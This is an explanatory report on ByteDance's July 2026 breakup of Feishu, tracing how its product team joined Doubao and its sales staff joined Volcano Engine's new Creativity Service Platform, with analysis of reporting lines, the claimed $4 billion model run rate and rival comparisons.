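# ByteDance's July 2026 reorganization of Feishu, Doubao and Volcano Engine

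## Feishu, Doubao and Volcano Engine before July 2026

On July 30, 2026, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, broke up Feishu, its workplace app. The people who design and build Feishu joined the team that makes Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant, and the people who market, sell and support it joined Volcano Engine, the company's cloud computing unit. Customers kept the same products and services, but, as Caixin Global reported, Feishu ceased to exist as a standalone business.

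ByteDance took in about 1.3 trillion yuan in 2025, more than half of it from the short-video apps TikTok and Douyin, TikTok's counterpart in China, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *AI重构公司，字节肢解飞书，豆包接驳抖音* (艾, 2026). That money supports the company's newer ventures, including an AI business that still runs at a loss. Liang Rubo, a co-founder who had been head of human resources, succeeded Zhang Yiming as chief executive in 2021.

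Two divisions, Seed and Flow, do most of ByteDance's AI work. Seed develops the models. Wu Yonghui, who spent 17 years at Google, joined in February 2025 to lead its foundational research, according to Caixin Global's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China's AI Race* (2026). Flow turns the models into applications, including Doubao. Zhu Jun, the founder of Musical.ly and a former head of TikTok, has run Flow since ByteDance decided to explore AI products in March 2023. Feishu and Volcano Engine were not part of either division.

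### What the three businesses do and how they earn money

Feishu, called Lark outside China, combines chat, a shared calendar, online documents, audio and video meetings and file storage in one app. ByteDance also sells Feishu tools for setting goals, hiring, reviewing performance and managing contracts. Feishu is ordinary software as a service (SaaS), which customers use over the internet and pay for by subscription. Companies pay a monthly price for each employee who uses it, known as a seat. One Feishu plan started at 120 yuan per seat per month in the summer of 2026, according to 丁 (2026), in *年化收入超30亿的飞书，成了豆包和火山的“小弟*.

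Per-seat income grows when customers hire. 艾 sees a conflict with AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. If an agent lets a company do the same work with fewer people, the company needs fewer seats, so a seller of seats that adds good agents may reduce its own sales. The argument is plausible, but Feishu's sales had not yet shown this effect by mid-2026, when they were growing quickly.

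Feishu has had a keen but fairly narrow following. It became known among young internet companies with a slogan saying that advanced teams use Feishu first, but it has had much less success in traditional industries. In *飞书走出字节核心圈*, the columnist 奇点湃 (2026) reports that Feishu has about 30 million monthly users and 18.9% of its market, while DingTalk, Alibaba's rival app, has about 200 million users and 32.7%. The column doesn't give a source for these figures, so they are best treated as rough estimates.

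Doubao is both an AI assistant for consumers in China and the family of models it runs on. The assistant has a sister app, Dola, for other countries, and ByteDance also sells the models to businesses. The assistant was free until June 24, 2026, when ByteDance added subscriptions at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month. Subscribers mostly get larger allowances. The cheapest tier allows at least five times as much use of an "expert" mode and an office-task mode as the free version, and the most expensive allows ten times as much as the cheapest. Everything that had been free stayed free, and ByteDance told users that the free version was enough for most everyday purposes. At the time of the reorganization on July 30, Doubao had an enormous audience and high computing costs but had only begun to earn money from consumers.

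Volcano Engine, which ByteDance launched in June 2020, sells computing power, data platforms and technical services to other companies. Its president, Tan Dai, has led it since its early days. Its fastest-growing business is model-as-a-service (MaaS), in which customers send requests to a Doubao model over the internet and pay for each token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. A customer that automates more work therefore pays Volcano Engine more, regardless of its headcount.

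By June 2026 the Doubao models were processing over 180 trillion tokens a day, up 1,500-fold from 120 billion when ByteDance released them in May 2024. *字节越来越善变了* (2026), from the business-news site 虎嗅, reports that people in the industry question what this figure means. Douyin, the news app Toutiao and the Doubao assistant all run on the same models, each has hundreds of millions of users, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the total comes from ByteDance's own apps and how much from paying customers. The token count is therefore good evidence that ByteDance uses its models heavily, but much weaker evidence of sales.

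The research firm IDC gives Volcano Engine 49.5% of China's public-cloud MaaS market, the largest share of any company. In cloud services as a whole, however, Frost & Sullivan's figures for 2025 give it 13.4%, compared with Alibaba Cloud's 40.1%. 奇点湃 compares the two figures and concludes that Volcano Engine leads only in MaaS. Volcano Engine had revenue of 12.5 billion yuan in 2024 and a target of more than 25 billion for 2025.

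Feishu and Volcano Engine shared many customers and could pass sales leads to each other, but for years nobody had a strong reason to combine them. *字节调整飞书、火山、豆包组织架构，ToB业务走向一体化* (2026), from the technology outlet 钛媒体, describes a fairly clear division of labor before large language models, with Feishu handling collaboration within companies and Volcano Engine supplying the underlying infrastructure. A company could buy one without needing the other.

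### Feishu's standing inside ByteDance

Feishu began as a tool for ByteDance's own staff. In late 2016, after trying the products on the market, the company decided to build its own. Xie Xin took charge of the project and would lead Feishu for the next decade. By the end of 2017 the whole company was using it. ByteDance tested it with outside customers in China in 2018, then opened Feishu to the public and introduced Lark abroad in 2019. In early 2020, as the pandemic caused a sudden demand for remote work, ByteDance offered the commercial version free for three years to all small and medium-sized businesses, and to organizations fighting the epidemic.

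Feishu's standing within ByteDance peaked in November 2021, when Liang reorganized the company into six business units, each with its own product, engineering and sales staff under one head. Liang combined Feishu with two internal departments to form one of the units. Its head, Xie Xin, reported directly to the chief executive, as the other five heads did, so the office app formally ranked level with TikTok despite its modest sales. Caixin Global lists the other units as Douyin, TikTok, Volcano Engine, the education business Dali and the games business Nuverse. S&P Global (2021), drawing on Reuters, gives the same list but with BytePlus instead of Volcano Engine as the unit for business services.

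At ByteDance's anniversary meeting in March 2023, Liang told staff that the company's research and development spending on Feishu and Volcano Engine was "no lower than" its spending on Douyin and TikTok, but that the return on investment was "not very worthwhile". He added that doing enterprise services well was important to ByteDance becoming a good technology company. 虎嗅 quotes only the level of spending, as a sign of how much ByteDance hoped to gain from business customers. 奇点湃 quotes the whole remark. It reads the comment on returns as a financial judgment and the comment on enterprise services as a judgment about values, and concludes that the financial judgment prevailed.

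That reading fits Feishu's later history, but a poor return in 2023 cannot by itself explain why Volcano Engine grew in the 2026 reorganization while Feishu disappeared. Liang's complaint covered both units. Between 2023 and the reorganization, the demand for AI models had changed for Volcano Engine.

Feishu meanwhile shrank. According to 奇点湃, it cut more than 1,000 jobs in late 2022, during layoffs across ByteDance. On March 26, 2024, Xie Xin announced a second round in a letter to all staff. The same column estimates that this round cut about 20% of roughly 5,000 people, or some 1,000 jobs, and quotes Xie's aim of returning to the state of a start-up on its first day. Dated headlines in *飞书*, a running index of Feishu news on the technology site DoNews, confirm the announcement and the "day 1" language but give no headcount. The index also lists a June 2024 report, unconfirmed at the time,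 that Feishu's president, Zhang Nan, was stepping down to become an adviser. ByteDance never filled the post again. In May 2025 Feishu also lost its personnel software, Feishu People, whose product and engineering staff moved to the group's information systems department.

Feishu kept growing throughout this period, with sales of more than 3 billion yuan in 2025, but it became less important within ByteDance. In 2021 it had been one of a handful of bets on the company's future beyond video, and by 2025 ByteDance had found a much bigger one.

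### Doubao becomes the priority

At an all-hands meeting in late January 2026, Liang set "Scaling New Heights" as the company's keyword for the year and said the height he meant was the Doubao and Dola assistants. In *ByteDance CEO Says the Company's Primary Focus is Doubao/Dola AI*, Sun (2026) reports his reasoning. Liang argued that a very large opportunity arises in computing only every 15 to 20 years, and that AI is at least as significant as the PC and the internet. He also argued that companies have less and less time to seize these opportunities. Competition over the PC lasted more than a decade, but the iPhone and Android had won in smartphones by 2011, four years after the first iPhone. If he is right, a company that spreads its effort over many products may enter the competition too late.

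Liang acknowledged that Doubao still trailed the world's best assistants. Two other points from the meeting are relevant to the July reorganization. One was that the assistants should bring ByteDance's existing products and services together. The other was Liang's view that ByteDance's models would become well-rounded only if the company did well both in consumer assistants and in selling model access to companies (MaaS), which had been Volcano Engine's fastest-growing business over the past year. Sun's account does not mention Feishu.

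Caixin Global reported in March that ByteDance had set aside nearly 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) for AI in 2026, with more than half going to chips. ByteDance spent another billion yuan on an exclusive partnership with the Spring Festival Gala, the Lunar New Year television broadcast, and gave away over 10,000 gadgets that ran on Doubao models during the show. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 4.5 billion yuan on cash subsidies for their AI apps that holiday season.

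Doubao had 227 million monthly users in December 2025, according to Caixin Global. The research firm QuestMobile counted about 345 million in the first quarter of 2026 and 382 million in June, up 172% from a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen app had 167 million in June and DeepSeek had 130 million, so Doubao had more users than its two nearest rivals combined. Most of the growth since December came in the first quarter, when the gala took place, which suggests that the promotion helped, although the December figure may have been counted differently.

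These are consumers, and nearly all of them use the app for free. The numbers show that Doubao was by far the best-known AI product in China, but they don't show whether companies would trust it with their documents. Feishu had ten years of experience handling company documents.

On June 23, at Volcano Engine's FORCE conference, Liang repeated the January message to an outside audience. Liang said that climbing the AI peak was the most important thing for ByteDance, and that the company had for several years been narrowing its range of businesses to concentrate on AI, and within AI on better models. Liang also said MaaS was becoming one of ByteDance's basic businesses. The chief executive's account of the company's purpose now included both Doubao and Volcano Engine, but Feishu's place in it was less clear.

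### Earlier steps toward a merger

The first formal link between Feishu and Doubao dates from September 24, 2025. That day Zhao Qi, until then the head of human resources for ByteDance's AI teams, took over Doubao's products, reporting to Zhu Jun. TAIBO's *ByteFlow team adjustment* (2025) adds that Feishu's product manager, Tong Yao, began reporting to Zhao on a dotted line, meaning that Zhao became a secondary manager in addition to Tong's main one. The purpose was closer cooperation between Doubao and Feishu's office tools. Qi Junyuan, a former head of Feishu's products, was already managing Doubao's desktop version.

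奇点湃 counts ten months from that day to the breakup and writes that the dotted line had turned solid. That is a fair description but weak evidence of a plan, because dotted-line reporting is common and Xie Xin still ran all of Feishu and reported to Liang. A simpler explanation would be that ByteDance wanted the two products to work together, first tried coordination, and ten months later settled for a single boss.

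In February 2026, a rumor spread that ByteDance would merge Feishu into Volcano Engine. *飞书年入30亿，还是被豆包“收编”了* (2026), in the magazine 中国企业家, attributes the rumor's fading to the sudden popularity in China of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent nicknamed "the lobster" there. Users give OpenClaw instructions through a messaging app, and Feishu was the only Chinese one it supported. Developers therefore flocked to Feishu and its results reached a new high, which made the unit awkward to abolish.

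The magazine published this on July 31, the day after the breakup, and the other accounts of the rumor also date from after the event, so hindsight may have made it sound more accurate than it was. Even as reported, the rumor was only half right. Feishu's sales side did go to Volcano Engine. The product team, which mattered more to what Feishu would become, went to Doubao, and nobody seems to have predicted that in February.

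ByteDance was already integrating Feishu and Doubao. It built some of Feishu's functions into Doubao's paid version, which launched on June 24, according to *字节AI业务大调整* (赵, 2026). In mid-July, Feishu's feature for answering questions from a company's own files switched to Doubao, and ByteDance's employees reportedly had Doubao inside their Feishu accounts before that. 中国企业家 also notes that Feishu had held a large annual conference since 2023 but held none in 2026, instead presenting its new features by online broadcast after a launch event in March.

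The last item commentators list is a letter Liang sent to all staff on the evening of June 29, 2026, the first in four years. 证券时报's *时隔四年，字节跳动CEO梁汝波再发全员信*, published the following afternoon, gives that date, and 上海证券报's *时隔四年，字节跳动新调整* agrees, so accounts that place the letter in July are mistaken. 奇点湃 gives the letter's keyword as "removing business barriers", which would make it look very much like notice of the breakup a month later.

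Reports from the time of the letter do not support this. They describe a letter about company culture in which Liang restated ByteDance's mission, grouped its management ideas under four headings and revised its leadership principles, which now number ten. Under these principles, managers should set high goals, keep an outside perspective and spend time close to the front line. The principle closest to the subject of barriers is "Context over Control", by which Liang meant sharing information fully and reducing approvals and meetings so that people near the work can decide quickly. The principles were to count in performance reviews from mid-2026. None of these reports mentions Feishu or barriers between businesses. The keyword may be the columnist's own summary, influenced by later events.

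Liang wrote in the letter that ByteDance pursues its mission by trading computation for intelligence, then using intelligence to improve creativity and experience. A month later, on July 30, the company joined Feishu's sales staff to Volcano Engine and named the result the Creativity Service Platform. DoNews' *字节跳动To B战略升级* traces the word "creativity" in that name to Liang's sentence.

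## Feishu's product team joins Doubao

ByteDance announced the breakup in an all-staff email on the morning of Thursday, July 30, 2026. 中国企业家 reports that the email went out at 9:30 and that the change took effect that day. But a 钛媒体 article that cites several sources and treats the email as already sent is time-stamped 9:13. The article is long and includes a quotation from an industry executive and a history of a similar attempt at Alibaba, so its author probably didn't write it in a few minutes. Either the email went out before 9:30 or 钛媒体 knew of the plan in advance.

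At 9:54, 凤凰网科技 published a two-paragraph version from people close to ByteDance, *字节两大产品团队整合* (2026). By 10:45, the blogger 开柒 had published the plan and the company's explanation of it in *字节重大调整* (2026), on the financial news site 华尔街见闻. All three accounts give the reporting lines in nearly the same words, so they evidently copied one text. Their agreement is good evidence of what ByteDance wrote, but it doesn't count as three separate confirmations. The South China Morning Post also saw an internal memo, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance quietly makes $4bn a year from AI* (2026), which is based on the newspaper's report.

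ByteDance confirmed the change the same day. Caixin's *Tech Brief (July 31)* (2026) and Chen and Lv's *China’s ByteDance, Alibaba Merge AI Office Tools in Push to Commercialize AI* (2026) both describe it as a company announcement. The main facts are therefore not in doubt, but it is less certain where Feishu's engineers went and how much authority its head, Xie Xin, kept.

### Two organizations with two heads

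ByteDance divided Feishu between two organizations. Zhao Qi, the head of Doubao, took the product team. Tan Dai, the head of Volcano Engine, took the marketing, sales and customer-service staff into the new Creativity Service Platform. Some coverage describes Doubao, Feishu and Volcano Engine as merging into one, including *字节AI办公大重组* (2026), a September article by 董静 for 华尔街见闻 whose headline uses the phrase "three into one". That reasonably describes what ByteDance wants to offer customers, but the company did not combine the three into a single unit.

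奇点湃 points out that Feishu was the only one of the three that ByteDance split up. Volcano Engine and Doubao both gained staff, and the merged product team kept Doubao's name and head. If Tan still reported directly to the chief executive, Liang Rubo, as Volcano Engine's head did under the 2021 structure, then no one below Liang had authority over both halves of Feishu.

ByteDance had already split product and sales this way for the business editions of TRAE, its coding tool, and Coze (扣子), its platform for building agents. According to 钛媒体, the product side of those editions belonged to Doubao's organization, while Volcano Engine sold them. Feishu now followed the same pattern, although it came with its own sales force and, by 中国企业家's count, about 4,000 staff.

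The two heads named here were in place as of July 30. By December 8, Xiao Mo had taken over the Creativity Service Platform from Tan, according to a staff letter from Liang that 凤凰网 (2026) published as *字节梁汝波发全员信*.

### The reporting lines

From July 30 Xie reported to Zhao, no longer to Liang.

| Person | Manager before July 30 | Manager from July 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Xie Xin, head of Feishu | Liang Rubo | Zhao Qi, who reported to Zhu Jun, who reported to Liang |
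| Tong Yao, Feishu's product manager | Within Feishu under Xie, with a dotted line to Zhao | Within the new Doubao product team under Zhao; ByteDance has not published the exact line |
| Zhao Qi, head of Doubao | Zhu Jun, who reported to Liang | No change |

The least certain name in the table is Zhu Jun, also known as Alex Zhu. Zhao began reporting to Zhu in September 2025. The passages of the July 30 email quoted in the press do not mention Zhu, and most accounts trace the reporting line only as far as Zhao. However, an article by the account 潮涌AI, carried by 虎嗅 on July 31, places Zhu between Zhao and Liang as overall head of AI. That matches the September arrangement, and none of the July reports describes a change, so Zhao very probably still reported to Zhu.

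黄青春, a staff writer at 虎嗅, lists six executives who attended an all-hands meeting on August 6. The list includes Liang, Zhao and Tan but, somewhat oddly, not Zhu. It shows how prominent Zhao had become, but it is poor evidence of who reported to whom.

潮涌AI also quotes a ByteDance insider who complained on social media that Xie had fallen "several levels" and now stood three below Liang. The three-level gap matches the table, but Xie had already been one level below Liang, so the drop was two levels.

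### Where the engineers went

At a software company, "product team" can mean only the product managers and designers who decide what to build, or it can loosely include the engineers who write the code. 钛媒体 and 凤凰网科技 mention a product team and a go-to-market team (the staff who market, sell and support the product) but don't mention engineers. TechNode's *ByteDance restructures AI business, merging Doubao and Feishu product teams* (2026) doesn't either. Readers could easily assume that the engineers moved with the product managers.

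The Next Web lists the engineers separately and writes that they joined Flow, the division that builds Doubao. This is a secondhand account of the South China Morning Post's report, but the newspaper had seen the memo. The claim is also plausible because it would put the engineers in the same division as Feishu's product managers. No other account places them elsewhere, so Flow is the best available answer, though only one source supports it.

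It is unclear whether the engineers reported to Zhao. If the memo did list them separately from the product team, they may have joined an engineering department within Flow that has its own head. ByteDance has often worked this way. In the December letter, Liang said the company built its early teams on two ideas, one of which was to organize the core businesses by function instead of as self-contained business units. Under such an arrangement, Zhao would decide what Feishu should become but would need to agree with an engineering manager on who builds it and when. ByteDance has not published how many engineers moved.

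### Zhao Qi and Xie Xin

Zhao came to Feishu from the business side of ByteDance. After early jobs at Douban, a reviews and social networking site, and Wandoujia, an Android app store, he joined ByteDance in 2017. He worked on earning revenue from its products and ran a central team that helped them gain users. In 2021 he took over Pangle (穿山甲), an advertising platform, after its head, Xu Yujie, left. 中国企业家 credits him with a smooth handover and continued growth, and describes him as well known inside ByteDance for making money from products.

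In 2022 Zhao moved to human resources, where he worked under Hua Wei, the group's head of HR, and gradually took charge of personnel work for the AI teams. He stayed in that job until September 2025, when ByteDance put him in charge of Doubao. Published accounts of his career include no work on office software or, before Doubao, on AI products, but they do include a good deal of experience in making money, which Doubao needed. In the first half of 2026 Doubao cost tens of millions of yuan a day to run and earned less than 1 million, according to figures from the news outlet 晚点 cited by 中国企业家.

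By July 2026, Xie had worked at ByteDance for 12 years and spent ten of them building Feishu. Feishu's best-known feature under Xie is an online table that works as both a spreadsheet and a simple database. It has more than 10 million monthly users, and one table can hold 10 million rows of live data. In July 2025, Xie said it was at least 12 months ahead of the version in Alibaba's DingTalk. DingTalk had made its version free the month before, which was making it harder for Feishu to charge for its own.

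Xie put off Feishu's profit target to 2030. According to 奇点湃, he said in 2024 that AI would not drastically change office work in the short term. In July 2026, ByteDance reorganized its office software around AI agents. Xie had not commented publicly on the reorganization by July 31.

### Demotion, or the experience Doubao lacked

Several writers treated the change as a demotion. 中国企业家 puts the word in quotation marks and notes that Xie was no longer independently in charge of a business, for the first time in his ten years leading Feishu. 开柒 writes that ByteDance demoted Feishu and broke it up, and guesses that its managers were unhappy. Judged by reporting lines alone, these writers are right, because Xie lost his direct line to the chief executive and Feishu's sales, marketing and customer-service staff moved from him to Tan.

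The explanations for the demotion are weaker. Feishu's results don't explain it, since its annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) more than doubled in the year to the second quarter of 2026. 潮涌AI attributes the demotion to a generational shift, saying that Xie belongs to a group of managers who excelled at winning traffic and turning it into revenue, while ByteDance now prefers younger people who grew up with AI. Xie's and Zhao's careers don't fit this explanation, because Xie made his name by building a product, while Zhao came up through advertising and user growth.

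Other writers saw Xie's arrival as a gain for Doubao. 钛媒体 argues that his strength is product work and that he can apply what he learned at Feishu to an office platform built around agents. 郭静 argues similarly in a DoNews column, *飞书不再独飞，字节要做大豆包* (2026), that almost ten years of understanding how companies work is the experience Doubao needs most as it becomes such a platform, and that moving Xie there is how ByteDance usually operates. The argument has some force, because Doubao began as a chatbot for individuals and nothing in Zhao's background would supply this knowledge.

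Both views can be true, since a company can lower a manager's rank to use his skills elsewhere. Whether Xie gained anything depends on whether he received authority over Doubao's own work features or kept looking after Feishu under a new boss. In the published text of the email, ByteDance still called him the head of Feishu and gave him no new title, which slightly favors the second possibility.

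Liang later tried to reassure people about Feishu's standing as a product, though he did not restore Xie's old reporting line. On September 15 he appeared at Feishu's annual conference for the first time. In July, 中国企业家 had written that Feishu had not yet held one in 2026. Liang said Feishu was the product he had held back longest at ByteDance, with more than two years of polishing before its release. 董静 reports that observers took both his attendance and the event's title as endorsements, since the title put Feishu before Doubao Work, ByteDance's new AI office product.

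### What one product team can decide

By mid-2026 Doubao and Feishu were both adding AI features for office work. In an article on 虎嗅, 彦飞 writes that their products overlapped and the teams did not share what they had built. Feishu had Aily, a platform for companies to build agents, while Doubao's paid version had an office-task mode and its own tools for editing documents. ByteDance also had TRAE Work, an office agent related to its coding tool. 潮涌AI quotes the agent developer 蒋青云, who thought the coding tool was very good but TRAE Work only average, and said the products would be in an awkward position unless ByteDance brought them together.

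Some integration was possible without a merger. About a month before the breakup, the two teams linked Doubao and Feishu accounts and let people add Feishu contacts in Doubao's chat. This prompted speculation that ByteDance was moving into social networking, which the company denied. Linking accounts still leaves difficult questions, because an employer controls a Feishu account and decides which files and groups each employee may see, whereas a Doubao account belongs to an individual. If an employee asks Doubao to summarize a contract stored in Feishu, someone has to decide whether the summary may stay in the employee's personal chat history and whether it should disappear when the employee leaves the company. Two teams with separate heads would have to negotiate the answer and could end up taking a disagreement to Liang, but after July 30 Zhao could settle it.

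Before the merger, ByteDance was already moving toward one assistant in both Feishu and Doubao. But as a separate unit, Feishu had a good reason to keep developing its own AI products, because they sold well. More than 90% of its new customers in the second quarter of 2026 also bought them. A manager responsible for both apps can drop one of two competing features without either team losing to a rival unit.

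A single team can also make one plan for features. 中国企业家 quotes an industry insider, under the pseudonym 阿凯, who says ByteDance chose not to build a separate office version of Doubao because it did not want to duplicate existing work. Feishu already had the contact lists, messaging, meetings and documents that such a product would need. The team can instead plan how to adapt these parts so that an agent can use them as well as a person. Feishu had opened 247 functions to agents by March 2026 and 767 by September. This work began months before the merger, so the merger does not explain all of the increase, but a joint plan should speed it up. When ByteDance launched Doubao Work in August, it told Caixin (2026) that the aim was to coordinate product and technical resources better.

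A single plan has a drawback for Feishu's customers, because their requests now compete with those of Doubao's far larger audience. Feishu's users are more likely to pay, which should matter to a manager with Zhao's background. But the person who decides between the two groups is no longer responsible only for Feishu.

The reorganization also separated Feishu's salespeople from its product managers. Both groups used to answer to Xie, who could decide whether to build a missing feature when a large customer threatened to leave over it. From July 30 the salespeople answered to Tan and the product managers to Zhao. 奇点湃 expects this to cause friction and predicts that Feishu will get the blame whenever the two sides fail to coordinate.

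## Feishu's sales staff join Volcano Engine

The half of Feishu that deals with customers joined Tan Dai's new Creativity Service Platform (创造力服务平台), a unit that markets, sells and supports ByteDance's cloud services. According to the email published by 凤凰网科技, these services include access to AI models (MaaS) and subscription software (SaaS), such as Feishu. They presumably also include the computing power and data tools that Volcano Engine already sold.

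Lin Chan, Feishu's head of sales, and Shi Zhijun, its head of strategy and marketing, moved to Volcano Engine with their staff. They began reporting to Tan, who led the platform until Xiao Mo replaced him later in the year. ByteDance has not published how many of Feishu's roughly 4,000 staff went with them.

Accounts differ slightly on what Volcano Engine contributed. TechNode writes that Feishu's staff merged with Volcano Engine's team, while 丁 writes that they merged with its "corresponding" team, which would mean only its sales and support staff. In that case, Volcano Engine's engineers stayed outside the platform but still answered to Tan. Volcano Engine's salespeople therefore still shared a boss with the engineers who build their products, while Feishu's salespeople no longer did.

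### Two sales forces with the same customers

Before the merger, several ByteDance sales teams could approach the same company. 彦飞 writes that customers found this a poor experience, and 奇点湃 writes that Feishu's and Volcano Engine's salespeople had long fought each other in front of customers. Neither names a customer or a lost deal, so it is hard to judge how often this happened.

Feishu and Volcano Engine salespeople could, however, have competed for the same customer. If a manufacturer wanted an assistant to answer questions about its contracts, a Feishu salesperson would suggest moving the contracts into Feishu and paying for its AI features. A Volcano Engine salesperson would suggest building the assistant on a Doubao model and paying for tokens. Both proposals would use ByteDance's models, but each salesperson would have a reason to argue against the other's. After July 30, Tan could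 decide which to offer, or offer both in one contract. 黄青春 expects the single sales system to lower the cost of winning customers, but doesn't estimate by how much.

Volcano Engine already sold products that other divisions built, such as the Doubao models and the business editions of TRAE and Coze. Feishu was a bigger addition because its salespeople had their own methods and a strong reputation. 阿凯, the pseudonymous insider whom 中国企业家 interviewed, ranks them above Volcano Engine's salespeople and among the best in Chinese business software, perhaps second only to Huawei's. That is one person's opinion, but it suggests that Tan gained sales expertise as well as more staff.

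Feishu's sales staff might help with a problem that Tan described in a June 2026 interview (Cheng, *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices*). He said that business software could connect AI models with the companies that want to use them, but that China's software industry was too weak to do this well, so ordinary companies found it difficult to use the models directly. He added that many companies, especially those that did not start out as digital businesses, believed in AI but did not know how to apply it. Feishu is the kind of software he meant, though he wasn't talking about it.

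Volcano Engine's largest customers need less of this help. By June, it had more than 1 million business and individual users. Over 200 business customers had each used more than a trillion tokens in total, double the number of such customers in December. Tan said almost none of the original 100 had left.

An early joint offer combined the two ways of charging. By August 2, according to 丁, a pop-up on Feishu's website advertised a bundle of Doubao's professional version and a Feishu plan from 99 yuan a month, 47% less than the two cost separately. 丁 sees the offer as a direct result of the reorganization, but the two product teams had been linking their apps for months and could have planned it earlier.

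### What the $4 billion figure means

Alongside the reorganization, ByteDance announced that its large-model business had reached an annualized sales run rate of $4 billion, based on average consumption in July (财新, *字节跳动调整AI业务架构 大模型业务ARR为40亿美元*, 2026). ByteDance said this exceeded the combined figure for China's other model companies.

A run rate is revenue over a short period scaled up to a year. Here it implies about $333 million a month. ByteDance announced the figure on July 30, so a July average could not have covered the whole month. The Next Web overstated the figure when it wrote that ByteDance "now makes about $4bn a year from AI". The business would earn that much only if it kept up July's pace for twelve months.

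The abbreviation ARR is also confusing because ByteDance uses it to mean annualized run rate for the model business and annual recurring revenue from subscriptions for Feishu. Each dollar of Feishu's ARR is somewhat safer, because subscribers have usually agreed to keep paying for some time, while customers who pay by the token can send fewer requests the next day.

ByteDance did not list the products it counted. English-language coverage, including Caixin Global's, often calls this a language-model business, but the Chinese term, 大模型, means "large model" and can include image and video models. The difference matters because of Seedance, ByteDance's video generator. Tan told Cheng in June that Seedance was bringing in more money than language models and accounted for more than half of the year's growth in MaaS.

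虎嗅's *豆包40亿美金ARR，照样得面临终极叙事* (2026) puts Seedance's revenue at over 1 billion yuan a month, or about $2 billion a year. If that is right and ByteDance included it in the $4 billion, video made up about half of the total. But the monthly figure may be too high. Tan said on June 23 that revenue from Seedance 2.0, the current version, was lower than rumored, according to 第一财经's *火山引擎谭待：Seedance2.0收入没有传言那么高* (2026).

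It is also unclear whether the $4 billion includes the Doubao app. Tan said in June that the app was not part of Volcano Engine's business, according to 钛媒体's *火山引擎谭待：豆包还是会保持免费，专业版办公任务模式搭载2.1Pro模型*, but the $4 billion is for ByteDance's whole model business, which could include it. Including the app would probably make little difference, because its reported income in the first half of 2026 was less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from commissions from Douyin's online store. That is at most $54 million a year, or just over 1% of the total. The new subscriptions would have raised this by July, but ByteDance has not published their revenue.

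Internal use could matter much more. ByteDance's own apps are heavy users of the Doubao models, and "average consumption" could include what those apps owe the model business on paper. Two comparisons suggest that the $4 billion covers more than Volcano Engine's sales of model access to outside customers:

- 虎嗅, citing the business-news site 36Kr, puts Volcano Engine's MaaS revenue at about 1.5 billion yuan for all of 2025. At 虎嗅's exchange rate, $4 billion is 27.2 billion yuan, or 18 times as much. Tan told Cheng that the MaaS market was growing five- to tenfold a year.
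- Volcano Engine reportedly raised its 2026 MaaS target from 10 billion to 15 billion yuan. At July's pace, the second half of the year alone would bring in 13.6 billion, so the new target would look very cautious within weeks.

Internal charges are one possible explanation. Overseas sales are another, since Tan said markets outside China accounted for almost half of Seedance's business, and ByteDance sells there under a separate brand, BytePlus. Or Volcano Engine may have grown faster than it planned. Tan told Cheng he had raised the target midway through each of the past three years, and he would not confirm the 15 billion.

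### The comparison with Chinese rivals

ByteDance did not name the companies whose combined sales it said it had passed. 虎嗅 collected recent figures for four likely ones.

| Company | Annualized figure | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 27.2 billion yuan | July 2026 | "Large-model business"; products not listed |
| Alibaba | Over 8 billion yuan | May 2026 | AI models and applications, including computing and industry projects |
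| Zhipu | About 6.8 billion yuan | July 2026 | Model access and a subscription for programmers |
| DeepSeek | 2.7–3.4 billion yuan | July 2026 | About 90% from model access |
| Moonshot, maker of Kimi | About 2 billion yuan | June 2026 | More than 70% from model access |

The four rivals' figures total about 20 billion yuan, so ByteDance's claim holds for this group. But the group leaves out Tencent and Baidu, among others, and Alibaba's figure was two months old. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, was aiming for 30 billion yuan by the end of the year. If Alibaba grew linearly toward that target, it would have reached about 14 billion by July, and the four together about 26 billion, leaving ByteDance narrowly ahead. However, Alibaba's figure covers more than models, so a strict comparison would lower it. ByteDance was very probably the largest seller of AI models in China, but its claim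 to outsell all the others combined is less certain.

The model business was much smaller than OpenAI and Anthropic, each of which The Next Web puts at many times $4 billion. It was also small within ByteDance, which made a net profit of $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. The model business's July revenue was about a tenth of ByteDance's average monthly profit of about $3.3 billion.

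### Six cents per million tokens

A run rate of $4 billion a year is about $11 million a day. The Doubao models processed 180 trillion tokens a day in June, so a crude division gives about 6 cents, or 0.41 yuan, per million tokens.

No customer necessarily pays the average of 0.41 yuan per million tokens. According to itnews' *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Denies IPO Plans, Unveils Doubao 2.1*, the Pro version of Doubao 2.1 costs 6 yuan per million input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens. Customers who send the same text repeatedly pay 1.2 yuan per million tokens for the repeated part, which is still almost three times the average. The site gives no author, but a small error in the prices could not explain such a wide gap. A cheaper version, Turbo, costs about half as much as Pro, which is still above the average.

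The main reason is that ByteDance doesn't sell every token. Tan has said that the 180 trillion includes internal use and the Doubao app, so the average spreads customers' payments over a huge amount of free and internal use. If ByteDance counted video sales and subscriptions, the average also combines very different products, and subscribers pay the same monthly fee however many tokens they use.

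The dates don't match either, but this matters less. Daily use rose 50% in the first half of 2026, or about 7% a month. If use kept growing at that rate in July, the average would fall from 6.1 cents to 5.7.

虎嗅 does the calculation in the other direction. It prices all 180 trillion tokens at the low end of what outside customers pay and gets 33 to 66 billion yuan a year, which implies a price of 0.5 to 1 yuan per million tokens. ByteDance's 27.2 billion yuan would be 82% of the lower total and 41% of the higher one, so the share of tokens that appear to earn money depends heavily on the assumed price. 虎嗅 treats the result only as a rough guide.

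Token counts also matter less to Tan than they once did. Volcano Engine used to emphasize them, but in Cheng's interview Tan chose revenue from tokens as the most important measure for MaaS.

### What Feishu earned and cost

The most common figure for Feishu's size, 3 billion yuan for 2025, comes from the magazine 财经, but writers who cite the magazine disagree about what it measures. 中国企业家 and 丁 call it ARR, while 奇点湃 and 潮涌AI call it revenue. 奇点湃 adds that it rose about 60% and that Feishu did not comment.

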